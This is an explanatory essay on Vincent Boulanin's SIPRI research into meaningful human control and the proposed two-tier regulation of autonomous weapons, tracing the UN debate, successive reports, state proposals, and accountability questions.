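# Vincent Boulanin on meaningful human control and two-tier regulation of autonomous weapons

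## The UN debate and Boulanin's early position, 2013 to 2019

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and much of the discussion has been about how much control people must keep over them. Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist, directs the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. He joined SIPRI in 2014 and began following the UN talks that year.

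### The weapons, the forum and the law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, defines these weapons in much the same way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile". The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. Such weapons do not need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and missiles that lock on to a target a person has already picked.

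The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons thought to cause excessive injury or to strike indiscriminately. After three years of informal expert meetings, its member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Both the GGE and the wider convention decide by consensus, so any one state can block a text. In November 2026, a CCW conference failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

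International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons whatever the CCW decides. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or order an attack to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. Each rule depends on a judgement about a particular place and moment, which autonomy makes harder. The ICRC argues that a commander who activates an AWS has to judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

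### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute over British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that weapon systems "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and had said that this could be "entirely legal". The campaign group Article 36 compared the two statements that April. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that a promise of human control means little by itself, because a person would set some of the mission's parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon.

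Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack. The people responsible would need adequate information about the target area, why an object was proposed as a target, and the likely effects of the weapon. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who weighed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the result. One attack could include several target objects, but the group thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

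Article 36 took the phrase to CCW delegates that November in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). The memo argued that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, controls very little. It also discussed a weapon already in service, the sensor-fused munition. A commander chooses the area the munition will search, and it strikes the first object there whose heat signature matches its settings, which might be an armoured vehicle, a tractor or a school bus. Control over such a weapon depends on its target settings, how large an area it searches and how long it runs unattended.

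The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) credited Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control", though it noted that "human control" was older and had already appeared in a 2012 US directive. According to UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), many states at the CCW's May 2014 meeting welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more work. UNIDIR pointed out that "meaningful" is subjective and that speakers had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control. Some people thought the concept required an operator to make every critical decision, while others thought a reliable and predictable design was enough. The phrase still appears in the headline of the ICRC's statement of 18 November 2026, *Autonomous weapons*.

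### The 2017 mapping study

Boulanin came to the talks concerned about their factual basis. He told Extance (2019), in *A scientist's opinion*, an interview for the European Science-Media Hub, that myths about AI and robotics were circulating among the participants, and that he did not think a constructive policy discussion was possible until people understood what the technology could and could not do. He responded with a one-year survey of existing technology. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) published the results in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* as the GGE opened its first meeting. Maaike Verbruggen had joined SIPRI as a research assistant on the project, and SIPRI called Boulanin the main author in its launch statement.

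The two combined a literature review and expert interviews with a dataset that held 381 military systems by April 2017. Of these, 175 were armed and 195 were not, and they could not tell whether the other 11 were. They looked at systems deployed or under development in twelve large arms-producing countries, tried to find three independent sources for each system, and graded the reliability of what they found. They said the dataset was "not intended to be comprehensive", and they left out most guided munitions because mapping them would have required a separate study. The counts therefore do not measure what share of the world's weapons is autonomous, but they do show that certain kinds of autonomy were already in service, which was the point in dispute.

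Autonomy turned out to be common and mostly mundane, used most often to help machines move. At least 154 systems also used it in targeting, from identifying and tracking targets to, in some cases, attacking them. The underlying software dated from the 1970s. It compared sensor readings with stored signatures, and its performance dropped quickly in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. Machine learning in weapons was still experimental in 2017, largely because engineers could not predict how a trained system would react to unfamiliar data.

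Most of the weapons that could engage targets by themselves were defensive. At least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems. A typical example is the American Phalanx, which protects ships at close range. It checks whether an incoming object is approaching, how fast it is moving and whether it is on course to hit the ship, and can then fire without an order. A person supervises and can stop it. Militaries meant to let these systems fire automatically only when an attack came too fast for a human to respond.

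Boulanin and Verbruggen cautioned that human supervision does not always prevent errors. They cited the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, who were in control throughout, were under stress and expecting an attack. They mistook the airliner for a descending combat aircraft and fired. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that effective supervision depends on training and on an interface that people can read in an emergency.

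The only offensive weapons they knew could find and attack targets unaided were loitering weapons, munitions that circle over an area, search for a target and then dive onto it. Operators steered most models remotely. Only four operational systems (the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, all Israeli) could find and attack targets without an operator, and their fully autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for destroying air defences, chiefly by homing in on radar. People set the search area, flying time and category of target before launch. When Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, it reportedly kept a human in the loop.

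"The only offensive type" is a little too strong. The same report describes the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, which picks out armoured vehicles in a designated area and can operate after launch with no human involvement. The claim holds only if one treats guided munitions as a separate category, as the report does for practical reasons. Still, in 2017 these weapons generally attacked a narrow range of objects within limits set by people.

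The ICRC reports that militaries still use AWS mainly against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians, but that constraints on locations and targets are loosening. It also reports growing investment in swarms, AI for targeting and offensive AWS such as loitering munitions.

### Function, and the trouble with "full" autonomy

The report ends with eight recommendations to the GGE on what delegates should discuss. None is for or against a treaty, and three bear directly on human control.

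Boulanin and Verbruggen's first recommendation was that delegates discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of treating autonomous weapons as a single category. They had found that experts used the word "autonomous" in different ways. Some meant that a machine could run without human involvement, while others meant that it could cope with uncertainty and choose its own course of action. Governments had then built rival definitions on these usages. The United States defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, could select and engage targets without further human intervention. The United Kingdom required that it be capable of understanding "higher-level" intent. A Harpy meets the American definition but not the British one, so the two governments could agree on a rule for "autonomous weapons" and have different machines in mind.

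Asking which *task* a machine performs alone avoids some of this. Autonomous targeting raises many legal and ethical worries, while autonomous navigation raises few. One weapon may do both, and the degree of human control may change during a mission. The paper argued that delegates should not look only at targeting, because swarming or better navigation can make a weapon more dangerous without affecting the decision to fire.

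They also urged the GGE to drop its focus on "full" autonomy, partly for practical reasons. The US Department of Defense, which in their view had the only clearly articulated strategy, said it wanted machines to complement human decisions, not replace them. A debate about fully autonomous weapons would thus focus on something military planners were not obviously seeking and leave more immediate problems unaddressed.

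The deeper argument is that no weapon is ever "fully" autonomous. People always limit a weapon's freedom of action at some level, and its programming is always the product of human plans and intentions. Autonomy therefore changes the kind of decisions people make, and where and when they make them, but people remain involved. If that is right, the question is what control they should keep and how to keep it adequate as weapons become more complex. Boulanin repeated the argument to Extance in 2019 and added that even a soldier is not fully autonomous, because he belongs to a hierarchy that monitors and limits what he can do.

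Article 36 had accepted in 2013 that a person would always set some parameters, yet it kept calling for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". The disagreement is partly about what "fully autonomous" means. Campaigners used it for a weapon that no one can stop or redirect once it is running, and Boulanin and Verbruggen themselves wrote of the Harpy's "complete autonomy" in that sense. Their argument that some human control always exists works against the idea of a machine entirely free of human purposes, which few people at the talks were proposing to build. It also applies to a landmine, since someone decides where to lay it and what weight will set it off. The argument does not show whether there is enough human control, and Boulanin and Verbruggen did not claim that it did.

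The comparison with a soldier is weaker, because a soldier has legal duties and can be tried for breaking them, while a weapon has no such duties. The ICRC insists that the people who plan, order or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and cannot leave that judgment to a machine. The comparison does show that acting within limits is compatible with a good deal of independence, but not that limits on a machine have the same effect as limits on a person.

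Boulanin and Verbruggen proposed case studies to find out how much control is enough. They suggested loitering weapons because these were offensive and already in use. Delegates could vary the complexity of the area, how long the weapon circles and the operator's role during that time, and ask at what point its use becomes illegal or morally unacceptable. They also suggested a swarm of small drones, which militaries had tested but not formally deployed, and which might need a new model of command because it can serve so many missions. The approach drew partly on Article 36, which had asked states in 2013 to explain how they kept control over weapons they already had. The variables also resemble the control measures that SIPRI would set out in 2020.

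### The 2019 interview

By January 2019 Boulanin did not think states could find a "technology centric" definition of autonomous weapons, meaning one that lists concrete technical characteristics. He told Extance that it would be extremely difficult to agree on terms that clearly separate existing systems from future ones. The 2017 findings show why. Phalanx and the Harpy already select and attack targets without further orders, so a definition based on that ability would include weapons that many armed forces own and regard as unproblematic. A stricter definition, like the British one, might not cover any weapon that anyone is likely to field.

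Boulanin preferred to ask what level of human control is acceptable. That is a better question, but it only partly avoids the old difficulty, because a standard of control also has to be applied to the weapons states already have. In 2014, UNIDIR recorded a warning from the analyst Paul Scharre that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control that had been put to the CCW that May.

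Boulanin also did not expect to find a single right level of human control, saying there was no "one size fits all". It might be enough for people to program a weapon and then field it, he said, or an operator might need to supervise it constantly, or at least be able to take back control. A counter-insurgency campaign differs from a war between China and the United States in which advanced weapons act very fast, and a city differs from open land or the deep sea. A single rule could be so strict that it made a ship's missile defence useless, or far too permissive for a crowded street.

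Boulanin also observed that small arms were killing people while states debated autonomous weapons, and that one could argue the international community should deal with small arms first. He still valued the debate because it made states discuss the military use of AI at all.

In SIPRI's 2017 launch statement, Boulanin asked how people could maintain "adequate or meaningful" control over the weapons they use. He used the same two adjectives in 2019, but had not yet said what would make control adequate or meaningful.

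## From a general label to specific requirements, 2020 to 2021

In 2019 the GGE affirmed eleven guiding principles, one of which holds that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. States still disagreed about what this principle required. "Meaningful human control" was the best-known name for the standard they lacked, and those who tried to define it differed on whether it could serve as a rule.

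### The dispute over the label

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini, academics at the universities of Cagliari and Naples, wanted to keep the phrase "meaningful human control". They conceded that the requirement was so far "little more than an empty box". But they argued that anyone can understand the phrase, and that its vagueness helps governments with different positions talk to each other. It also lets delegates discuss how much control people should have instead of arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins.

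They proposed to specify what human control requires by asking what it is for. In their view, it has to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, keep someone legally answerable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. They then ranked five levels of control. At the highest, a person picks the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program attacks unless a supervisor vetoes it, and at the lowest, it attacks with no further human involvement.

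The two highest levels would be the default for all weapons. States could agree on exceptions, such as for missile shields like Israel's Iron Dome, where a veto might be enough. *Toward a normative model of Meaningful Human Control over weapons systems* (Amoroso 2021) justifies the strict default by uncertainty about how AWS will behave, and offers the scheme as a basis for binding rules.

Musco Eklund (2020) was more sceptical. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a master's project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, compared the definitions of four civil society bodies with the positions of five states and groups of states. Much of the content recurred: control of the context, an understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, accountability and ethics. Yet Musco Eklund concluded that the concept was "still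 not sufficiently defined to form the basis of any regulation". Words like "understanding" have to be interpreted anew in each case, and the parties disagreed on basic questions, such as whether an operator must always be able to call off an attack. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents much of the developing world, wanted direct human control and supervision at all times. Sweden thought that people could exercise meaningful control before launch, as they already do with munitions that nobody can recall.

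Vagueness alone does not disqualify a legal standard. IHL already relies on words like "excessive" and "feasible", which commanders must interpret case by case. The disagreement is a more serious objection, because a treaty could use the phrase and leave Sweden and the Non-Aligned Movement each believing its own position had prevailed.

### The 2020 report

Boulanin's first detailed answer was *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published in June 2020. He wrote it with Neil Davison of the ICRC; Netta Goussac, a lawyer who moved from the ICRC to SIPRI that year; and Moa Peldán Carlsson, a SIPRI research assistant. The report drew on a workshop in Stockholm where experts worked through fictional uses of AWS on land, at sea and in the air. SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, wrote in the preface that the findings did not prejudge how states should regulate these weapons.

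The four dropped "meaningful" but kept "human control" as their framework, and gave three reasons for keeping it. The phrase was in common use and had wide support at the GGE. It avoided a definition tied to technology, which new machines would soon make outdated. It also pointed to the central worry, that people lose control over the use of force.

Delegates had also proposed "appropriate", "sufficient" and "adequate", paired with nouns such as "judgement", "involvement" and "supervision". Boulanin and colleagues held that "at some level" all these terms express the same recognition of the problem. The terms do share a concern, but the remedies they imply differ more. The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Musco Eklund notes that the United States treats "appropriate" as flexible. The Non-Aligned Movement's term, "direct control", is much less flexible.

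Treating the terms as near-equivalents did let the four get on to what control must achieve. Their guiding requirement has two parts:

- The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific place where it will operate. This takes an understanding of both the weapon and the surroundings.
- Users must exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack, so they need effective influence over how the weapon functions.

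Neither part is enough alone, because a well-tested weapon might do what its designers predicted in an attack that nobody had thought about, and a commander might think hard about an attack and still be wrong about what the weapon will hit.

Much of the argument comes from IHL. No stored target profile can settle how much harm to civilians is "excessive". Circumstances also change, and a house may stop being a lawful target once enemy soldiers leave it. Boulanin and colleagues held that an attack begins when someone activates the AWS, because from then on everything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. The user's judgement therefore has to stay valid while the weapon is searching.

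They added an ethical concern that better sensors would not remove. A soldier may hold fire out of mercy even when the law permits shooting. A weapon that fires whenever its sensor readings match a target removes that choice, unless someone is watching and has time to intervene. For weapons aimed at people, they thought supervision or even direct remote control would probably be necessary in all circumstances.

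People can meet the two-part requirement through three types of control measures. One type limits the weapon itself by restricting its targets, the area and time of its search, and the force it delivers, and by adding a fail-safe that shuts it down outside those limits. The choice of target matters a great deal because a warship is military by nature, while a bridge becomes a lawful target only through its location or use, which sensors cannot easily establish.

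Other measures control the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. These measures can fail, as they did with landmines. Armies fenced and marked minefields, but civilians kept getting hurt, and the 1997 Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

The remaining measures rely on human–machine interaction, which in 2020 included only supervision and intervention during use. If a person actively controls the selection and attack of each target, the weapon is remote-controlled and not an AWS.

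Boulanin and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether every attack needs all three types. In one passage they say that "all foreseeable scenarios" do. In another they allow that a weapon aimed at objects might be used without supervision in some narrow circumstances, if its settings and surroundings give the user enough certainty. Allowing exceptions fits better with their finding that no single combination suits every situation, a point Boulanin had also made in a 2019 interview.

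### A loitering weapon and a jammed link

Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon to destroy air-defence radars. An operator watches the search over a radio link and can call it off. The commander might choose quite different settings depending on whether the enemy can jam that link. The figures below are illustrative.

| Setting | Dependable link | Link the enemy may jam |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Several types of military radar | One type, used only by enemy air defences |
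| Search area | 20 km by 20 km | 5 km by 5 km |
| Search time | 3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Operator | Watches throughout and can abort | Watches while the link lasts, but the plan does not depend on it |
| Fail-safe | Ends the search at the boundary or time limit | The same, with no signal needed from the operator |

Boulanin and colleagues say that users who face an adversary have to plan for jamming, and that the possibility of jamming increases the need for other controls. Here the area falls to a sixteenth and the time to a ninth, which leaves fewer places where the commander's assumptions could be wrong and less time for them to go out of date. These reductions do not make the attack 144 times safer, because one apartment block next to a radar can matter more than hundreds of empty square kilometres.

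Controls on the environment help less, because a commander cannot fence off enemy territory and can only choose radars away from civilians and check the area shortly before launch. If a radar stands among homes, tighter settings will not be enough. According to the report, users cannot rely on planning assumptions alone where targets are among civilians and circumstances may change quickly. Since supervision is not guaranteed either, the commander would have to use another weapon or call off the attack.

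A more cautious commander could set the weapon to abort whenever the link drops. But the enemy could then defeat it with a jammer, and it would lose the ability to work without a link, which is one of the main military attractions of AWS. Amoroso and Tamburrini would leave the commander less discretion. They treated loitering as a compelling reason to apply the two highest levels of control, so unless states had agreed on an exception, a person would have to choose each radar and a jammed link would end the attack. The 2020 approach, which lets the commander make up for lost supervision with tighter settings, suits more situations but relies more on the commander's judgement.

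Numbers like those in the table belong in the plan for a single attack. Boulanin and colleagues warned that trying to capture human control in technical detail would be difficult and "perhaps counterproductive". Their specific requirements were limits on certain types of AWS and on how and where people use them, together with duties to supervise and intervene. They left open whether states should adopt these as binding rules, non-binding standards or guidance on best practice.

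They also insisted that human involvement in earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, by contrast, calls the label a "loaded political concept" and argues that the debate should count the control that designers, developers and campaign planners exercise. The two positions are compatible as long as early control adds to the user's judgement and does not replace it. A designer who narrows the radar profile still cannot know who will be near the radar when the weapon is used.

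### Why supervision is not enough

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues for prohibiting weapons that leave people out of the loop, while accepting some that a person supervises, under restrictive conditions. However, people are poor supervisors of machines. Boulanin and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to assume that the machine is right. The more reliable operators believe a system to be, the less attention they pay to it, so a good safety record can weaken supervision.

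Operators also make the opposite error of ignoring or overriding a system that was right. Boulanin and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner as an example. An operator who has been idle for hours may also not grasp an emergency in time. The researchers trace two friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot air-defence systems in Iraq in 2003 to this problem. The commander in charge asked afterwards how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

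Requiring a person to approve each target does not necessarily help. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if the operator merely rubber-stamps the machine's choice, the weapon is in effect an AWS, even if it appears to be remote-controlled. Article 36 had made a similar point in 2013 with its example of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. This complicates drafting a rule, because the same hardware can fall on either side of the definition depending on how carefully the operator thinks. An inspector could confirm that a weapon has an approval button, but would find it much harder to tell what the operator knew before pressing it.

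More staff can help. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run military robots safely:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Nh is the number of people, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload needs three people. If the formula held for larger groups, a swarm of 50 drones with one payload each would need 101, which would defeat much of the purpose of a swarm. The formula is a rule of thumb for safe operation with no legal force, and it doesn't account for how difficult the task is or how fast events move. It does show that a single human supervisor is not always enough.

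Better training, better screens and active tasks for operators also help. Boulanin and colleagues even suggest it might be better to keep targeting under direct remote control, except where people are too slow, as in defence against incoming missiles. For the rest, they rely on the other control measures.

### The 2021 report and two readings of the law

A year later, in a SIPRI project with Goussac and Laura Bruun, a research assistant, Boulanin examined what existing law requires. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021) adopts the GGE's phrase "type and degree of human–machine interaction", and states that it does so to avoid the unresolved debate over "control", "judgement" and the other terms.

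The phrase covers elements of control and judgement throughout a weapon's development and use, so it is much broader than "human–machine interaction" was in 2020. Setting the loitering weapon's search area counts as human–machine interaction in the 2021 sense but not in the earlier one. The neutral wording doesn't imply a standard that some arrangements fail, as "meaningful control" at least does, because any use of a weapon involves some type and degree of interaction. The three therefore looked for a standard in IHL.

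They concluded that lawful use arguably depends on people being able to do three things:

- **Foresee** reliably whether the weapon's effects would break the law. A weapon that keeps learning after launch may fail this test, and so may a predictable weapon in an unpredictable place.
- **Administer** the weapon while it operates, so that its effects stay within the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.
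- **Trace** what it did back to the people responsible.

For the radar attack, this might mean testing which signals the weapon homes in on, limiting its search, and logging who set those limits. Tracing is the main addition to the 2020 requirement, which included accountability but gave little detail on how investigators would establish it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest recording the chain of decisions and using on-board recorders for sensor data and communications. Without such evidence, a commander might blame a malfunction for a deliberate crime, or an enemy might trick the weapon into an unlawful strike for which its user is held responsible.

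Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found a deep division over how much IHL requires people to do themselves. On one reading, only effects matter, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. They cite submissions by Israel, Russia and the United States for views of this kind. Russia argued that autonomous weapons remove operators' mistakes and so make accidental attacks on civilians less likely. On the other reading, which they associate with Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, the law also requires people to make certain judgements. Supporters of this reading say that no formula can weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Some states took an intermediate position, holding that only people bear legal duties but that they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines when this reduces harm.

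For now the two readings often lead to similar practice, because machines are poor at judging context. Under both, the user is expected to foresee unlawful effects, and at the 2019 workshop supporters of each had accepted all three types of control measures. Practice would diverge if the technology improved. If tests showed that the radar-hunting weapon made fewer mistakes than human crews, the operator would be unnecessary under the effects reading, while under the other a person would still have to judge each attack, however good the weapon's record. More testing cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the law requires of people.

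States are divided in the same way over supervision. IHL obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. Some states infer that someone must always be able to intervene. Others reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, that a general duty to supervise could outlaw missiles that nobody can recall after launch, and that people add little when fighting happens at machine speed. The missile example is a good argument against a blanket duty, but it is less persuasive for loitering weapons, because the situation can change much more during a three-hour search than during a two-minute missile flight.

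Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac also reopened the question of when an attack begins. The possibilities they listed included when the weapon is activated, when it identifies a target and when it selects one. If an attack begins at selection, the legal judgement about a radar must be made at a time when the operator may have lost the link to the weapon.

The 2021 report found that IHL gives no general answer on what type and degree of human–machine interaction it requires. It asked states to spell out their own readings and test them on concrete cases, such as a swarm of anti-personnel weapons in a populated area, but did not choose between the two readings. The 2020 report was firmer, stating that people must retain control and judgement over the use of force in specific attacks for legal, ethical and operational reasons. Boulanin and Goussac co-wrote both reports, so the later one's caution probably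 reflects its task of mapping disagreements among states more than a change of mind.

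## The two-tier approach and what each tier would contain, 2021 to 2026

From 2021 a growing number of states at the GGE favoured a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons or uses and place limits and requirements on all others. This is a middle course between a ban on every AWS, which would outlaw the missile defences of most navies, and a treaty that only repeated IHL, which would change little.

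Earlier treaties already work this way. The CCW's 1995 protocol on laser weapons bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it obliges armed forces to take precautions, including training, when they use other lasers. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts three of the convention's five protocols as two-tiered. Laura Bruun co-wrote the 2021 SIPRI report with Boulanin but is the sole author of this one. She lists four ways of dividing the tiers for AWS:

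- prohibitions and limits in one tier, positive duties in the other
- rules for development in one, rules for use in the other
- outright prohibitions in one, limits and duties in the other (the version she adopts)
- a ban on "fully" autonomous weapons, with limits and duties for "partially" autonomous ones

The last version is hard to square with Boulanin's argument in 2017 that no weapon is ever fully autonomous.

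### What three proposals would ban

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended prohibiting two kinds of AWS: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. It wanted limits on the rest, such as restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the area and duration of use, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and requiring supervision by a person who can intervene in time. These limits resemble the control measures in the 2020 report. That report did not call for the prohibitions, which are the ICRC's own.

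Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden submitted a joint paper to the GGE in 2022, proposing to outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control" and outside a responsible chain of command. States would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people keep appropriate control and remain accountable.

China's paper of the same year divided AWS into unacceptable and acceptable systems. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and keeps learning in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would cover only weapons that meet all five criteria.

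The proposals differ a good deal when applied to imaginary weapons:

| Weapon | ICRC, 2021 | Seven European states, 2022 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering weapon that hunts air-defence radars in a set area | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Allowed |
| Similar weapon that hunts foot soldiers | Banned | Allowed within limits | Allowed if an operator can stop it |
| Weapon that learns new targets after launch | Banned if its effects are unpredictable | Doubtful, since a person still launches it | Banned only if it meets the other four criteria |

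### Boulanin on the 2022 proposals

The GGE had ten written proposals before it in 2022. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, his section of the SIPRI Yearbook 2023, Boulanin divided them by whether their sponsors considered existing IHL sufficient. Britain, Russia and a group led by the United States thought it was and offered voluntary measures to help states comply with it. The others wanted new limits and requirements. He counted China and the seven European states among these, although neither of their papers expressly called for a treaty.

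Boulanin found that the proposals agreed on some points. Every proposal took IHL as the baseline, so any weapon that nobody can use lawfully is in effect already prohibited. Every proposal also treated human decisions as necessary both to comply with the law and to keep someone accountable. States had begun to specify which design features and forms of human–machine interaction would make a weapon lawful or acceptable. Boulanin saw an "emerging consensus" that the two-tier approach was a useful way to discuss regulation, though a handful of states remained opposed. Even the United States and its partners acknowledged that their proposal was not necessarily incompatible with a two-tier approach.

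States still disagreed about what to put in the tiers. Some only wanted to restate or clarify IHL, while others wanted to go beyond it because of human rights and ethical concerns. Argentina and Palestine, like the ICRC, wanted to ban anti-personnel AWS, and Chile and Mexico recommended that weapons allow for constant human supervision. States also disagreed about whether the rules should be legally binding.

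The agreement Boulanin describes is limited. A state can support a ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully without giving up any weapon it has or wants, because it will not regard its own weapons as unlawful. He reported the competing proposals without choosing among them.

### A ban that might cover nothing

Boulanin and Verbruggen argued in 2017 that people always limit a weapon's freedom of action at some level. If they are right, no weapon operates "completely outside human control", because people wrote its target profile and launched it. The ban proposed by the seven European states might therefore cover almost nothing. Boulanin does not draw this inference in the Yearbook.

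China's criteria lead to a similar result in a different way. A weapon that is indiscriminate by nature is already unlawful, and each further criterion can only reduce the number of weapons covered. The radar-hunting Harpy would not be covered even if nobody could recall it, because it attacks a specific kind of military target and does not learn.

The inference about the European paper depends on what "control" means. If any human influence counts as control, no weapon falls into the category. But control can also mean a standard that human influence may fail to meet. For example, a commander can launch a weapon without the reasonable certainty and judgement that the 2020 report required. A ban on weapons that make this standard impossible to meet would cover some weapons. However, the word "completely" makes that reading less plausible, and without it states would have to agree on how much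 control is enough.

Human Rights Watch called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), but it did not insist on that term.

A supporter of the narrow ban could reply that it is only meant to set a minimum. It would rule out certain weapons, such as one that picks its own missions and cannot be recalled, before anyone builds them, while the limits and requirements would govern the weapons armies use. There is precedent for this. In a blog post on earlier treaties, Bruun observes that the CCW's outright bans mainly apply to weapons that states had shown no military interest in, including permanently blinding lasers.

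The reply is a good defence of a narrow ban, but it makes the approach depend almost entirely on the second tier. If the limits in that tier are vague or optional, nobody is protected from existing weapons, because the ban covers none of them.

### Tracing violations to people

Boulanin has been more specific about accountability. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examined how a state or a person would be held responsible for an unlawful attack. A state can be responsible for any breach of IHL by its agents. Criminal liability is narrower, since it applies only to certain serious violations and generally depends on what the accused intended or knew.

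Suppose a loitering weapon sent to destroy a radar kills a family instead. The weapon may have malfunctioned, the commander may have known that people lived next to the radar, or a developer may have drawn the target profile too broadly. A commander who meant to hit civilians, or who knew that the harm to them would be excessive, could face prosecution. The law is much less clear about a commander who was only reckless. Bo and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, that the crime of indiscriminate attack has no international definition, and that failing to take precautions is not in itself a criminal offence.

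They also point out that developers, buyers, planners and operators all influence what the weapon does, and that states have not worked out how to divide the legal duties among them. Opaque software can make an investigation harder, though digital logs may make it easier.

In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, Boulanin and Bo (2023) used these findings to advise the GGE. They wanted states to clarify what a user must be able to foresee and do, so that a court can tell an accident from a crime. They proposed a "scheme of responsibility" setting out who should do what and where each person's role begins and ends. They also argued that traceability, already a concern of the 2021 report, should be a critical part of any further regulation.

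Traceability would appear in both tiers. Boulanin and Bo argue that if states decide to ban certain AWS, the ban should expressly cover technical features and forms of human–machine interaction that make it impossible to find the cause of a harmful incident. They do not say that states should adopt a ban. For lawful weapons, states could require records of the decisions people made and targeting software that investigators can examine.

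Such a ban could be very broad. Boulanin and Bo say it "could include unexplainable machine learning algorithms", and in the same post they describe the machine learning then used for target recognition as not explainable. This ban might cover many of the weapons that armed forces are now developing, whereas a ban on weapons beyond all human control might cover none of them.

Explainable software is probably not always necessary for assigning blame. If the records show that a commander sent a tank-hunting weapon into a crowded town, a court may not need to know why the software mistook a bus for a tank. Even perfectly transparent software is little help if nobody recorded who set the search area. The case for explainability is stronger when the commander took reasonable care and the weapon still hit a bus, because investigators then have to decide whether a developer was at fault.

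### Bruun's scenario exercise

Bruun tested what experts would put in each tier. In January 2024 SIPRI brought 22 of them to Stockholm, including government lawyers and policy advisers, academics, campaigners and ICRC staff. They assessed two fictional loitering weapons, considering first which features should be prohibited and then what restrictions should apply to the weapons' use.

The Alpha-100 hunts tanks over 20 square kilometres for up to two hours, with no operator able to intervene if the enemy jams communications. It follows fixed rules about shape, heat and height. In tests it recognised targets with 85 per cent accuracy in clear conditions and 65 per cent in cluttered ones. A later version used machine learning and reached 95 per cent, and a further one also attacked pick-up trucks with mounted turrets, at 88 per cent. (These figures do not reveal how dangerous the errors are.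 Overlooking a tank and attacking a tractor both lower accuracy, but only one of them kills a farmer.)

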